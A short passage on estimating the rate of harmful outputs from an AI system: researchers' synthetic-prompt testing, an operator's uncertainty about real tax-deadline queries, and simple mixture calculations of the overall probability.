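The researchers ran 100,000 ordinary prompts from their program and found no harm, so they think the rate of harm on the program's prompts is at most about 30 in a million. Their uncertainty about that rate is logical, but their uncertainty about real questions is empirical, as is most of the operator's uncertainty.

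With more computing time, the researchers could estimate their rate much more precisely, but the operator would learn nothing about what people will ask in April. Logs from one tax season would help the operator a great deal. The researchers could also use them to judge whether their program writes realistic questions, though the logs would not change the harm rate on the questions it writes.

Neither the operator nor the researchers should give one in a million as the overall probability for the next real query near the deadline. If the operator expects the rate to stay at one in a million unless the deadline raises it, the overall probability is at least 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 in a million. With the researchers' even odds, the same calculation gives at least 5.5 in a million. They would also have to allow for the change in temperature and standing instructions, which their credence about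 users' questions doesn't cover.
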